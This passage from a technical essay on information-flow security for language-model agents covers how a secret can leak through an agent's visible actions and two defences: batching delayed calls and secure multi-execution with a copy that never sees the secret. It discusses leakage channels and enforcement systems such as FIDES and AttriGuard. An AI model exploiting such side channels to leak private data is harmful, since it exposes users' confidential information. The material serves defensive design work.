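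The published tests don't establish how much information leaks through an agent's choice of actions. SecureClaw had a leak rate of 3.23% under attack on AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark, but this figure covers the agent's final answers and internal messages, not what an observer could infer from the actions it chose.

### Batching and delaying calls

An agent can hold its visible calls and release them together at a fixed time, sorted alphabetically. The observer then sees how many calls of each kind there were but not when or in what order the agent decided on them. In the six-step example, this lowers the maximum leak from 13.9 bits to 7.7. A fixed release time also hides the pause while GAAP waits for a user's approval, as long as the user answers before then.

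Batching leaves the contents and the totals visible. Delaying an entry for Quayside from noon to midnight doesn't make it less revealing unless the batch combines many people's actions. Smith analyzes such a case, a two-candidate election in which only each candidate's total is published. If each of *k* voters is equally likely to choose either candidate, the tally leaks log₂(*k* + 1) bits, and the chance of correctly guessing every vote from the tally is (*k* + 1)/2ᵏ. With six voters, that chance is 7/64, or about 11%.

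A company could publish how many of six employees will be away on Tuesday, without their names. If each is equally likely to be away or present, the number usually fits several combinations of people. But one time in 32, it is zero or six and reveals everyone's plans.

Batching delays visible calls, so it suits newsletters and calendar updates better than urgent tasks. It doesn't work when the agent needs the result of one visible call before it can choose the next. Flowsh, the labelled shell, already holds back a command's file changes until the command ends so that it can check their labels, but the time at which it releases them can still depend on a secret.

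### A copy that never saw the secret

The remedy with the strongest guarantee is to run the agent twice and let a copy without the secret make the public calls. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, developed this method for ordinary programs. With one secret level and one public level, it works as follows:

1. The system starts a private copy and a public copy of the same program.
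2. When the public copy asks for secret data, it receives a fixed default value instead.
3. Each copy's output goes out only on channels at its own level. The system discards the rest.
4. If the private copy needs public input, it waits for the public copy to obtain that input and then reuses it.

For example, step 4 keeps the program from asking a user the same question twice. It also prevents the private copy from affecting the outside world through a public request.

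Devriese and Piessens prove that every program satisfies noninterference when it runs this way, because the public copy never receives the secret. The proof also covers timing and whether the program finishes, provided that the public copy never has to wait for the private one. A program that was already secure produces the same output as before, as long as it would have finished normally. Label tracking, by contrast, has to block some harmless programs. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), all known methods that avoid such false alarms rely on running the program more than once.

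The original experiment used a JavaScript engine and seven standard benchmarks. Running the two copies one after the other took roughly twice as long or longer. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added only 2% to 25% to the time, but used 50% to 100% more memory. An extra benchmark that spent much of its time waiting for input and output ran faster, because the two copies could wait at the same time.

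In the clinic example, the public copy of the assistant always sees an inbox without the hospital's letter. It adds the staff lunch to the work calendar, which the basic FIDES planner would have blocked after reading the letter. The private copy reads the letter and books the appointment with the hospital. It also tries to add the appointment to the work calendar, but the system discards that call. The letter can't affect the calendar colleagues see, even if the model chooses its words at random, because the copy that writes the entries never receives it.

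An agent using this method would need about twice as many model calls, and more if there are several groups of observers with different permissions. The method also changes any task that depends on a secret. The worker asked for a calendar entry and doesn't get one. If the private copy needs to look up Quayside's opening hours on the public web, it waits forever under step 4, because the public copy has no reason to make that search. To avoid this, the public copy would have to look up all four clinics in advance.

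Randomness is another difficulty, because two copies of an agent may phrase the same search differently or make different plans for reasons unrelated to the secret. The private copy could then get stuck even on a harmless task. Devriese and Piessens see no fundamental obstacle to handling programs that make random choices, but they call a formal proof for such programs a considerable challenge.

Nobody appears to have published a version for language-model agents. AttriGuard also runs the model twice, but it uses the second run to decide whether the first run's call may go ahead. TightLip, a Linux system that Devriese and Piessens compare with their own, similarly ran a second copy of a program on files without the confidential data and looked for differences between the two runs. Such systems still send out the original run's calls, so stopping at the first difference can itself reveal something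 about the secret.

*Secure Multi-Execution*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, extends the method to programs meant to release some information. An agent built this way could pass one fact from the private copy to the public one, such as whether the worker will be away on Tuesday morning. Colleagues would then see an entry marked "away" and learn at most one bit, while the name of the clinic would stay in the private copy.
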